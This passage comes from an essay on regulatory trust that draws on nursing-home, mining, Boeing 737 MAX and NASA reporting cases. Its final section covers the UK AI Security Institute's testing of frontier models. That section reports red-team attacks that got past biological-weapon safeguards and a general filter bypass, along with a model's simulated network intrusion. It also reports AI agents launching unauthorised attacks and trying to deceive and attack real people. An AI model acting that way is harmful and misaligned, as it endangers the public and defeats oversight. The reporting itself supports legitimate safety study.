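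Praise had a clearer effect. The researchers asked inspectors how often they did things like give a home credit where it was due or encourage staff who did something well. Each extra point on the resulting scale was associated with 0.62 more standards met at the second inspection, after controlling for results at the first. A home whose inspectors were one standard deviation (2.43 points) above average on praise would have met about 1.5 more of the 31 standards. That gain is modest but worth having, since praise takes inspectors almost no effort. However, the inspectors described their general habits, so we don't know what they said in any particular home.

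Another of Makkai and Braithwaite's papers, *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), suggests that inspectors needed to do more than be pleasant. Reintegrative shaming means making clear that conduct is unacceptable while still respecting the person or firm responsible, so that they can recover their good standing. Homes improved significantly when their inspectors believed in this approach, and declined by about the same amount when inspectors were inclined to stigmatise homes that broke the rules. Homes with tolerant, understanding inspectors came out in between. The approach had a stronger effect where the home and the inspectors depended on each other, and no effect where they did not.

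Openness also seemed to benefit homes. Rickwood and Braithwaite (1994), in *Why Openness with Health Inspectors Pays*, studied the quality of the information inspectors got from the 410 homes. Good homes tended to be open with inspectors and poor homes closed. Openness helped inspectors improve care and kept homes from getting a reputation for covering things up. This fits the head of safety's situation well, but part of the link between openness and quality must come from good homes having less to hide.

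Fear of penalties had little effect on compliance. Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, found some support for the idea that homes complied better when their directors thought inspectors were likely to detect problems, but none for an effect of how likely or severe the punishment would be. In the 1996 paper, a measure that multiplied the perceived chance of detection by the chance and severity of each penalty, much like the expected fine in the disclosure calculation, also did not predict improvement. The range of penalties was narrow, so heavier ones might have had a different effect.

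### Dialogue first, penalties later

Braithwaite had by then developed a general theory of enforcement, called responsive regulation, with the legal scholar and economist Ian Ayres. Under this theory, a regulator starts by assuming good faith and relies on dialogue and advice. If the firm abuses that trust, the regulator moves up through warnings and penalties towards its most serious sanction, and it comes back down when the firm cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid, with most of the activity at the bottom and the harshest penalties at the top. Firms cooperate partly because they know the regulator can impose those penalties.

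The nursing home results are not an independent test of the theory, though they are often cited in its favour. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that several chapters of *Responsive Regulation* (1992) use data from the nursing home research. Evidence that other researchers collected in other industries is therefore stronger.

Escalation seems to work best when the firm can undo it. In both the United States and Australia, homes rarely appealed against a ban on new admissions. A New Jersey inspector told Makkai and Braithwaite that this was because the ban ended as soon as the home fixed the problem. Escalation also needs inspectors who are willing to go through with it. Braithwaite and colleagues visited one American home that had rats and serious failures in nearly every aspect of care. The inspectors thought it should probably close, but they responded weakly because a nursing home's lawyer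 had recently given them a miserable time in another case and they did not want to go through that again.

In *Trust in regulatory relations* (2013), Frédérique Six, who studies trust in public administration, objects to the logic of responsive regulation. The theory borrows its reasoning from tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating until the other side cheats and then retaliating. On that model a regulator either trusts or controls, and more of one means less of the other. Six argues that the two can reinforce each other, drawing on self-determination theory, which holds that people can adopt an outside demand as their own if it makes sense to them and leaves them some autonomy. If a regulator explains its controls and listens to the firm, those controls may strengthen the firm's commitment instead of replacing it.

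Six offers propositions for others to test, and the nursing homes give them some support. Inspectors checked all 31 standards in every home without waiting for a home to cheat, and the more effective inspectors also gave praise and listened during the same visit. This combination of trust and control is easier to explain with Six's account than with tit-for-tat.

### Mines in New South Wales

Mining in the Australian state of New South Wales shows what can happen at both ends of the pyramid. *Regulation and the Role of Trust* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009) compares the state's mines inspectorate before and after a disaster. Gunningham and Sinclair interviewed 151 people at 13 mine sites belonging to three companies, along with corporate managers, inspectors and union officials.

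For decades the mines inspectorate advised and persuaded, and hardly ever prosecuted. At the Baryulgil asbestos mine, where many people died of asbestos-related disease, it routinely warned managers of coming inspections, which gave them time to clean up and disguise the worst breaches. In the seven years before the disaster, 33 people died in the state's coal mines and nobody was prosecuted. The companies were very happy with the relationship. Gunningham and Sinclair describe it as verging on regulatory capture and find no sign that trust was ever in doubt.

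In 1996, miners at the Gretley colliery broke into old, flooded workings, and four of them drowned. The companies had relied on badly deficient plans of the old workings from a government department. The court held that the companies should have checked the plans themselves, and it convicted them along with two former managers. Under pressure from the main mining union, the state government set up an investigations unit staffed mainly by former police officers. By August 2008 there had been 33 successful prosecutions under an enforcement policy introduced in 1999.

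Inspectors said that managers who had once answered questions freely and handed over documents were now guarded, and one inspector estimated that 10 to 20 per cent would not talk without a lawyer. One company complained that lessons from fatal accidents took more than two years to reach other mines because nobody would speak while a case was running. Inspectors became defensive too, and many stopped giving practical advice in case a company later used it as a defence in court.

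Companies' main grievance was prosecution, especially of managers who had been careless at most, but they had others. They said the department had gone back on informal assurances, for example about allowing a type of diesel equipment underground. Some regional inspectors had also circulated official letters containing things mine managers had told them in private. The head of safety in the disclosure example fears this kind of leak, and here it did lasting damage although no law had been broken.

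It is much less certain how much the loss of trust harmed miners. Gunningham and Sinclair found no credible statistics either way, because deaths were too few to compare from year to year and records from before Gretley were poor. Much of their evidence comes from managers who had good reason to dislike prosecution, and trade unionists and some academics thought the industry was overreacting. The inspectors had less to gain from complaining, so their accounts of what they could no longer find out are harder to dismiss.

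A minority of inspectors kept the trust of their mines through all of this. One called himself "80 per cent advisor and 20 per cent policeman". They gave advice first, told managers in advance if they were looking at a serious breach, and turned to formal measures when a mine would not cooperate. Gunningham and Sinclair recommend something similar as general policy, with the inspectorate choosing cases by the risk a company created, its record and its degree of fault, rather than prosecuting almost automatically whenever someone dies. A few well-chosen prosecutions a year would be enough to keep the threat credible.

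That middle path is easier to describe than to return to. Researchers still know surprisingly little about how to repair trust in regulation once it has broken down, according to the University of York's *Rebuilding Regulatory Trust, but How?* (2026), which introduces an article by the political scientist Bernardo Rangoni.

### Watchful trust in nine countries

Nursing homes and mines are two industries in one country, but a European research project asked more generally whether trust works better with some suspicion mixed in. *Trust and distrust in public governance settings* (Verhoest, Latusek and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's survey, which covered finance, food safety and data protection. It ran from December 2020 to March 2021 in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Spain and Switzerland. The researchers approached 8,195 people, including legislators,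 officials, compliance managers at regulated firms and consumer groups, and 1,484 (18.1 per cent) replied.

Respondents rated their trust in each institution from 0 to 10. They also rated, on the same scale, how watchful their own organisation should be in case the institution's actions harmed it. The two ratings had only a weak negative correlation, and many people gave high scores on both. The project calls this combination watchful trust, and high trust with little watchfulness good-faith trust.

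Verhoest, Maggetti and colleagues (2025) found in *How trust matters for the performance and legitimacy of regulatory regimes* that people rated a regime's performance higher where watchful trust was common. Good-faith trust went with greater legitimacy, meaning that people accepted the regime's procedures and decisions. A lot of watchfulness reduced that legitimacy. Maggetti, Papadopoulos and Guaschino (2023), in *Trust and Distrust in Regulatory Governance*, the project's summary for policymakers, describe this as a possible trade-off and warn that blind trust may lead to capture. The New South Wales mines before Gretley are a good example of this.

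The survey measured performance as judged by people inside the system, who may mistake a busy regime for an effective one. It was also taken at one time, so it cannot show which came first. The watchfulness question is about guarding one's own organisation against harm, which is related to inspecting someone else's logs but different from it, so the survey supports "trust but verify" less directly than it first appears to.

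The project also found that people who dealt with each other more often were more likely to trust each other highly. People in data protection, the youngest of the three sectors, had less contact with each other and fewer high-trust relationships than people in finance or food safety. AI oversight is younger still, so one would expect it to start with fewer.

### When the firm knows more than its inspector

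A nursing home is one of the easiest places for an inspector to show trust, because if a manager abused that trust, the next team would probably find out within two years by walking down the corridor. The testers in the opening example have only five days to find the logging fault. Trust may still make the company more willing to tell them about it, as it seems to have made the homes more open with inspectors, but if the company doesn't tell them, the testers are much less likely than the inspectors to notice.

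The results on deterrence are discouraging because detection seemed to matter more than the size of the penalty, and detection is harder to achieve with AI. A government could raise its fines quickly, but learning to find well-hidden faults takes years and usually needs the companies' help.

Giving firms a hearing should transfer more easily to AI testing. Testers can show a developer their draft findings, listen to its engineers and explain what they changed and why, much as the inspectors did in their meetings with staff. But the developer might talk the testers out of a correct finding. In the nursing homes, independent ratings gave some protection against this. AI testers have nothing as settled as the 31 standards, so it would help if a second team, with no contact with the company, reviewed the same evidence.

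Mutual dependence helps too. Respectful disapproval worked in homes that had a continuing relationship with their inspectors, and frontier developers have such a relationship with their testers. A regulator can also stay firm more easily with a home that needs its money than with a developer that doesn't.

A regulator that knows less than the firm can inspect the firm's own controls. Under management-based regulation, discussed in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009), companies design their own processes for managing risk, and regulators or auditors scrutinise those processes instead of mainly checking compliance with detailed rules. A testing body could ask how an AI developer looks for faults, who can delay a release and what happened the last time somebody tried to delay one.

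But paperwork can improve while conduct stays the same. Mine inspectors told Gunningham and Sinclair that they fairly often found basic breaches at sites that had just passed a corporate audit. Braithwaite and colleagues call it ritualism when people follow regulatory procedures but lose sight of their purpose. In the home with the rats, inspectors had earlier required staff to write goals into residents' care plans. The staff wrote goals that were easy to meet, such as one resident going three days out of seven without putting food in her purse.

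## Boeing and the US aviation regulator: approval delegated to the firm

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, lets some of a manufacturer's employees make regulatory decisions on its behalf, rather than only inspecting the manufacturer's own controls. Boeing's staff approved most of the 737 MAX under this arrangement before two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

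The fullest account is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month investigation. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the report relies heavily on Boeing's and the FAA's own records, and the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee was also harsh, concluding that FAA leaders may have obstructed an official review of the crashes.

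### How a manufacturer approves its own aircraft

A company cannot sell a new model in the United States until the FAA has certified it. With delegation, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The company writes certification plans, which set out how it will show that each part of the design meets the rules.
2. The FAA decides which work to give its own engineers and which to leave to the company. In principle it keeps anything new or critical to safety.
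3. For the delegated work, authorised representatives examine the tests and documents and decide whether the design complies. The company employs, pays and supervises them, but they act for the FAA.
4. The FAA reviews their work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and issues a type certificate, which approves the design.
5. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA can delegate that decision too.

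The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same. It delegates because aircraft have become much more complicated, the company's engineers know them best, and the agency would need far more specialists to do all the work itself. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 people, 24 of them engineers. Boeing had about 1,500 authorised representatives, or more than 60 for each FAA engineer.

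Before 2005 the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers as its representatives, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the programme it then introduced, Boeing chose and managed the representatives itself, and Boeing managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's experts. This saved the FAA from answering many questions, but it also cut the agency off from people who might have warned it about problems. One engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would have, and that this check was gone.

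### What Boeing told the FAA about the flight software

In 2011, facing competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines sat further forward and higher, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing up too steeply into the oncoming air.

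Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training, which could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. MCAS put this plan at risk because the FAA might require more training for a new function.

In June 2013 a group of Boeing employees agreed to keep calling the software MCAS internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. According to the minutes, stressing that it was new might bring a "greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative, who was supposed to act for the FAA, approved the plan.

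On 30 March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds over the stabiliser, the tail surface that tilts the nose up or down. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. FAA test pilots in another Seattle office knew about it but didn't tell their colleagues. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew.

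Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. In a letter to the committee, one of Boeing's lawyers pointed out that employees had repeatedly named the system to the FAA and described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA some of this information. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, concludes that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process. Even so, the FAA seriously misunderstood MCAS and did not have a complete picture of Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash. It had received a good deal of accurate information about MCAS but had not learned how dangerous the system could be.

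The FAA had originally kept the safety analysis that covered MCAS for its own engineers, but in December 2016 it handed the approval to Boeing. Across the project, it had delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it certified the 737 MAX.

### What became of the objections

Several of Boeing's representatives noticed the faults that later mattered most, or knew of evidence about them:

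| Date | What a representative knew or asked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| From 2012 | A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes four seconds. | At least four representatives knew. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. |
| 2015 | Could a single faulty sensor affect MCAS? | Boeing went on using one sensor at a time. |
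| 2016 | Could pilots cope if MCAS activated repeatedly? | Colleagues found no breach of requirements and made minor adjustments. Nobody told the FAA. |
| 2016 | What would happen if the sensor data were wrong? | A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down at once. It did not do so in either crash. |
| 2017 | A cockpit alert, meant to show when the two sensors disagreed, did not work on most MAX aircraft. | A representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash. |

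No rule required the representatives to pass most of this on. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The two senior managers of the MAX programme knew about the survey but told the committee that they did not see pressure as a significant issue.

The representatives were in a similar position to the head of safety with the logging fault, but they had less to gain from speaking up. In the earlier calculation, disclosure is worthwhile when q < (b + dF)/(b + L). For a representative, the benefit b and the fine F for keeping quiet were both close to zero, while the loss L could be a career, so even a small chance of retaliation was reason enough to say nothing. Some cared enough about safety to raise concerns inside Boeing anyway, but they had no easy way to take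 a concern to the FAA after their colleagues had dismissed it.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the spare seat realised that the crew could switch off power to the stabiliser. They did so and landed safely, but the captain did not record this step in the log. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

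In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another faulty sensor reading, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

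### Managers who overruled their engineers

The FAA's own engineers also raised objections about the MAX and an earlier Boeing aircraft, and in several cases their managers sided with the company.

One dispute was about the MAX's rudder cable. In 1989 fragments from a failed engine had cut the hydraulic lines of a DC-10, and 112 people died when it crashed in Iowa. FAA specialists thought a similar engine failure could cut the MAX's cable. At least six of them refused to agree to the method managers proposed for Boeing to show that the design complied. An expert panel and a review board supported the specialists in 2017, but the responsible manager found the aircraft compliant. By the committee's count, at least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, had recommended otherwise.

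The other dispute was about the Boeing 787, whose largely carbon-fibre wings need protection from lightning. Boeing stopped fitting a copper foil that provided some of that protection, and built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before getting the FAA's approval. FAA engineers rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later, between the two MAX crashes. One FAA official thought Boeing had built the wings first so that refusal would look too expensive. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, replied that manufacturers can build what they like at their own risk, as long as they deliver nothing without approval.

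Managers are sometimes right to overrule specialists, and no crash has shown who was right about the cable or the foil. But an earlier dispute counts in the engineers' favour. During certification of the 787, an FAA engineer proposed enclosing its lithium batteries in a steel container. According to a former colleague, managers did not support this and left the decision to Boeing, which did not use one. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the fleet and then required a steel container.

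The FAA's safety staff described similar problems in a survey that ended in February 2020. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56 per cent of respondents thought that outside pressure, including from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Across the whole safety organisation, 49 per cent believed that nobody would act on their safety concerns, and 34 per cent gave fear of retribution as one reason staff did not report them. One respondent compared meetings with Boeing to going to a knife fight "with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff replied, and unhappy people may have been more likely to do so. Respondents were much more positive about their front-line managers, and 71 per cent said that theirs supported safety. The authority gradient seems to have been steepest higher up, where senior managers dealt with the company.

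The agency was also slow to punish. In 2015 Boeing settled a series of FAA cases for $12 million, with up to $24 million more to pay if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits over about the previous five years were more than $80 billion. Also in 2015, the FAA adopted a policy of addressing breaches through counselling and training where it could. Enforcement actions by its aircraft certification office fell by 90 per cent between 2012 and 2019. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid also starts with advice, but it depends on the firm believing that the regulator will escalate. In November 2018, when the FAA began a formal action over pressure on Boeing's representatives, the company asked for three extensions and then sent a response that the FAA rejected.

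### What changed after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. It gives the FAA a say in which company employees may act on the agency's behalf, lets those employees speak to the agency directly, and makes it illegal for supervisors to interfere with their work. Before delegating findings on critical design features, the FAA must also check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law changed the disclosure calculation by making it riskier to withhold information and safer to report it.

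In January 2021 Boeing also admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

The DOT Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations in its 2021 audit, and the FAA accepted them all, but the office doubted whether the FAA's oversight could reliably spot the next serious risk inside Boeing's delegated unit.

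On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel, called a door plug, for a repair and had not replaced the four bolts that held it in place. The FAA grounded similar aircraft, sent more inspectors to the factories and capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, then raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. A later inspector general audit found that weaknesses in the FAA's processes limited its ability to identify and resolve production problems at Boeing, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

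The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so the agency itself must have certified the aircraft whose door plug failed. Delegation of the final certificate therefore did not cause the failure. A final inspector could not easily have seen the missing bolts, which were behind the cabin wall. Taking a decision back from a company helps only if the regulator can check the facts on which the decision depends.

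The FAA has since let Boeing resume issuing those certificates in stages. In September 2025 it proposed fining the company about $3.1 million, partly because an employee had allegedly pressed a representative to sign off a MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. Later that month it let Boeing certify some MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) announced that over eight months the two had found comparable production quality, and from 20 July 2026 it allowed Boeing to certify all new aircraft of both types. FAA inspectors continue to audit the factories.

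Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test whether Boeing deserved the power, and a good example of watchful trust. The test was limited because Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was comparing the results. It also covered only the final check on each aircraft, so it could not show whether Boeing's representatives would now report a dangerous design feature like MCAS.

### Whether the FAA trusted Boeing

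The MAX is often taken as a lesson about misplaced trust, and some evidence supports this. The FAA left more and more to Boeing's judgement as the project went on. US airlines had one passenger killed between 2010 and 2018, and the committee thinks this record made both the FAA and Boeing complacent. Boeing then used its discretion in the way Baier warned about, passing off a commercial choice about how to describe MCAS as a technical one. The plan also fails her expressibility test, because it could not have worked if the FAA had known the reason for it.

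But many of the FAA's engineers did not trust Boeing. In February 2017, a month before the agency certified the MAX, unions representing its technical staff warned against expecting a company under financial pressure to always judge its own designs correctly. In 2019 an FAA employee objected that managers were delegating a safety assessment on the 787 simply because the agency could not keep up with Boeing's delivery schedule. These people relied on Boeing without trusting it, since they had too few colleagues to do otherwise. Their position resembles what MacKenzie and Moore call as-if trust.

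The FAA's actions after the crashes also suggest that it depended on Boeing. If it had delegated mainly because it trusted the company, it would probably have cut the delegation back sharply once it lost that trust. It did take back the job of issuing certificates for finished aircraft, which its own inspectors could manage. But it left Boeing's delegated unit in place, and in May 2025 it renewed the unit's authority for three years.

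The FAA's dependence on Boeing does not explain its decisions on the rudder cable or the copper foil, though, because its own specialists had the expertise to judge both and their managers overruled them. The committee calls this regulatory capture. The managers may instead have trusted Boeing's engineers more than their own, and the committee has too little evidence of their reasons to settle this. Most likely, the FAA's engineers depended on a company they distrusted, while some of their managers were too ready to believe it or too worried about its schedule. More staff would have helped the engineers, but managers also needed to give reasons for overruling them.

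### Reports that go to NASA

American aviation also has a system that gets people to report problems without having to trust the regulator. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and soon realised that pilots would be reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the programme to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The FAA still pays for the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

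Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can send in reports. NASA's analysts read each one, sometimes call the person who sent it, and then remove names and other identifying details. They return the part of the form that carries the name, stamped with the date, as proof that the person reported. They warn the FAA or others about urgent hazards and add many reports to a public database.

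FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports to punish anyone, except over accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a breach in some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the person:

- broke the rule inadvertently;
- reported to NASA within ten days;
- has had no violation in the past five years;
- was not involved in a crime or an accident, or unqualified for the job.

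NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports in a normal year and has received more than two million in total. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude has good reason to file one, because filing is free and may save the pilot's licence. Much of the reporting is therefore self-interested, and pilots need only trust NASA to keep their names secret, which it says it has always done. NASA could not have protected pilots from penalties by itself, so the FAA had to give up some of its power to make reporting this safe.

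NASA does not verify most reports to its safety reporting system and cannot order anyone to fix a problem. Because reporting is voluntary, the totals don't show how common a hazard is. In November 2018 a few American pilots used the system to complain about the MAX, one of them about how little the manual explained, but the Lion Air aircraft had already crashed. Design engineers at Boeing could have warned the FAA years earlier, but removing their names from a report would have done little to protect them because only a handful of colleagues knew about the simulator test.

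The same difficulty would arise with frontier AI. NASA can keep a pilot's report anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies could have sent a detailed report of a logging fault in an unreleased model, and the testers would probably guess which one did. Companies may still find it easier to report to a body that cannot punish them, as long as that body controls what reaches the officials who can.

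## The UK AI Security Institute: access to models without legal power

The UK AI Security Institute describes itself as a "mission-driven research organisation in the heart of the UK government". It tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and looks for weaknesses in their safeguards. No law allows it to demand a model, delay a release or penalise a company, so developers can talk to it without risking a fine, but it sees an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

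The UK government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (AI Now Institute, 2025) interpreted the UK institute's partnership with a military research laboratory as a turn towards defence. In May 2026 the UK institute had about 100 employees and £360 million of government money, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its American counterpart expected about $10 million that year. A Greek news report, reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, puts the British budget at about £66 million a year.

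### What the companies agreed to

The companies first promised access in May 2023, before the institute existed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, in Downing Street, and each agreed to let British officials test their company's latest models before release. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that after Sunak announced the companies would give "early or priority access", his officials had to work out what that meant. They asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it independently. The companies refused, because giving their most valuable property to one government would encourage others to ask for it. The officials then realised that they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately admitted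 that it had been a mistake.

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately) joined its session on testing. According to a 2024 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Sunak announced that laboratories and governments had committed to work together on testing new models before release. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is more cautious. In it, the participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. Developers remained responsible for designing and running safety tests, and governments accepted an increasing role in seeing that outsiders also test models "developed within their countries". No company undertook to hand a model to Britain, and limiting the governments' role to models developed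 in their own countries favoured the United States, where most of the companies were based.

Early in 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had shared models with the institute before releasing them, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The Center for AI Safety concluded that the Bletchley commitments seemed to have fallen through. The Bletchley text contained no duty to share models, so this was a little harsh on it, but the criticism was fair to Sunak's earlier deal with the three laboratories. According to The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta wanted to know how long tests would take and what would happen if the testers found a risk. These were reasonable questions to ask before handing over an unreleased product, and nobody had answered them yet.

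By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before public launch. TIME names Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two people told the magazine that the test of Gemini Ultra found no significant new risks.

### What the institute can see

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) said that the institute tests models before and after release and had tested more than 30. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are its established partners, and Microsoft signed an agreement in May 2026. Other participants are harder to identify. When an MP asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, Narayan (2026) replied, in a second answer with the same title, that the government gives no "running commentary" on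 the subject.

The clearest public terms are Google DeepMind's. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company promises the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models for 36 months, in an agreement that is voluntary and not legally binding. The two sides do not define priority or say how many days before a release access should begin. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their agreements, but both have described what they provided in 2025:

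- early versions of their safeguards, which let the testers find weaknesses before customers used them;
- versions of the models with some or all of the safeguards removed;
- internal documents, including detailed policies on what the models should refuse;
- live information from the systems that monitor users, which showed testers how close an attack had come to detection.

OpenAI also switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts. Ordinary customers get none of this access, which goes well beyond the chat window that officials settled for in 2023.

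The institute still doesn't learn how companies train their models, according to The Star. *Safety first?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, argues that it is very hard to judge whether a model has unforeseen dangerous abilities without knowing what is in its training data. Full access to a finished model also doesn't reveal what its developer already knows about it. In the opening example, the testers might work for five days with every safeguard switched off and still miss the logging fault, because finding it would take long tasks and some idea of where to look.

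The institute also has to trust the companies. It connects to models on the companies' own computers, and some researchers worried that a company could watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. TIME reports that, as a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the institute's tests or make individual testers identify themselves. The institute would struggle to check that a company keeps no logs on its own servers.

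### What the tests changed

The longest joint test with a published account ran from May to August 2025. The institute attacked the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons, first in ChatGPT Agent and then in GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the two teams met roughly once a week. Each time the testers found a way through, OpenAI strengthened the safeguard and the testers tried again. They filed more than a dozen detailed reports, and in response OpenAI repaired the product, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters. By the end, successful attacks on the whole system took much more skill and set off many alarms.

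Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that government testers found a general method of getting past its filters. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking only that method.

These are good results, although the companies chose which ones to report. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* supports their accounts but adds few details. Neither company reported rejecting a finding or delaying a release. The tests also addressed a problem both sides wanted to solve, since a developer gains nothing when a stranger misuses its model. A finding that required the company to delay a launch would be a harder test of the relationship.

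In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declined to release to the public because of its hacking ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level tasks that no model could complete a year earlier. The institute also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. The model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model could break into a well-protected one. The institute did not report any changes by Anthropic in response to the test. The test mainly helped people outside the company, because the institute published its results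 within six days of the model's announcement and advised British organisations on their own security.

The institute has also published findings unfavourable to a developer. It had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and on 28 September 2026, after the release, it reported that in simulations the model launched unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models. It has disclosed a failure of its own as well. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents it was testing, with internet access and some filters off, had tried to deceive and attack real people and organisations.

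### Why companies cooperate without being forced

In the earlier calculation, inspection and fines raised the threshold for disclosure from 0.2 to 0.5. A testing body that cannot impose penalties can reach the same threshold by being more useful. If b, the gain from fair treatment, rises from 2 to 8 while L, the loss from unfair treatment, stays at 8, the threshold b/(b + L) is 0.5.

That help is useful only if the testers are good. The institute has hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and many of its staff turned down much better pay. Staff below senior leadership earn up to £145,000 a year, while some had offers worth millions of dollars from AI companies. People who have worked in an AI lab also know what access to ask for and whom to call, but hiring them increases the risk of the cultural capture that von Knebel describes.

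Some of the institute's leading figures have handled conflicts of interest better than others in government. Ian Hogarth, its chair, sold an early stake in Anthropic after he joined, giving up a large gain as the company's value rose. ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs, records in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) that Sunak applied to become a paid senior adviser to the company. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role there while remaining chair of a public research funder. The Commons committee chair Chi Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Both moves make it harder to persuade the public that testers are impartial, though neither shows that a tester went easy on Anthropic.

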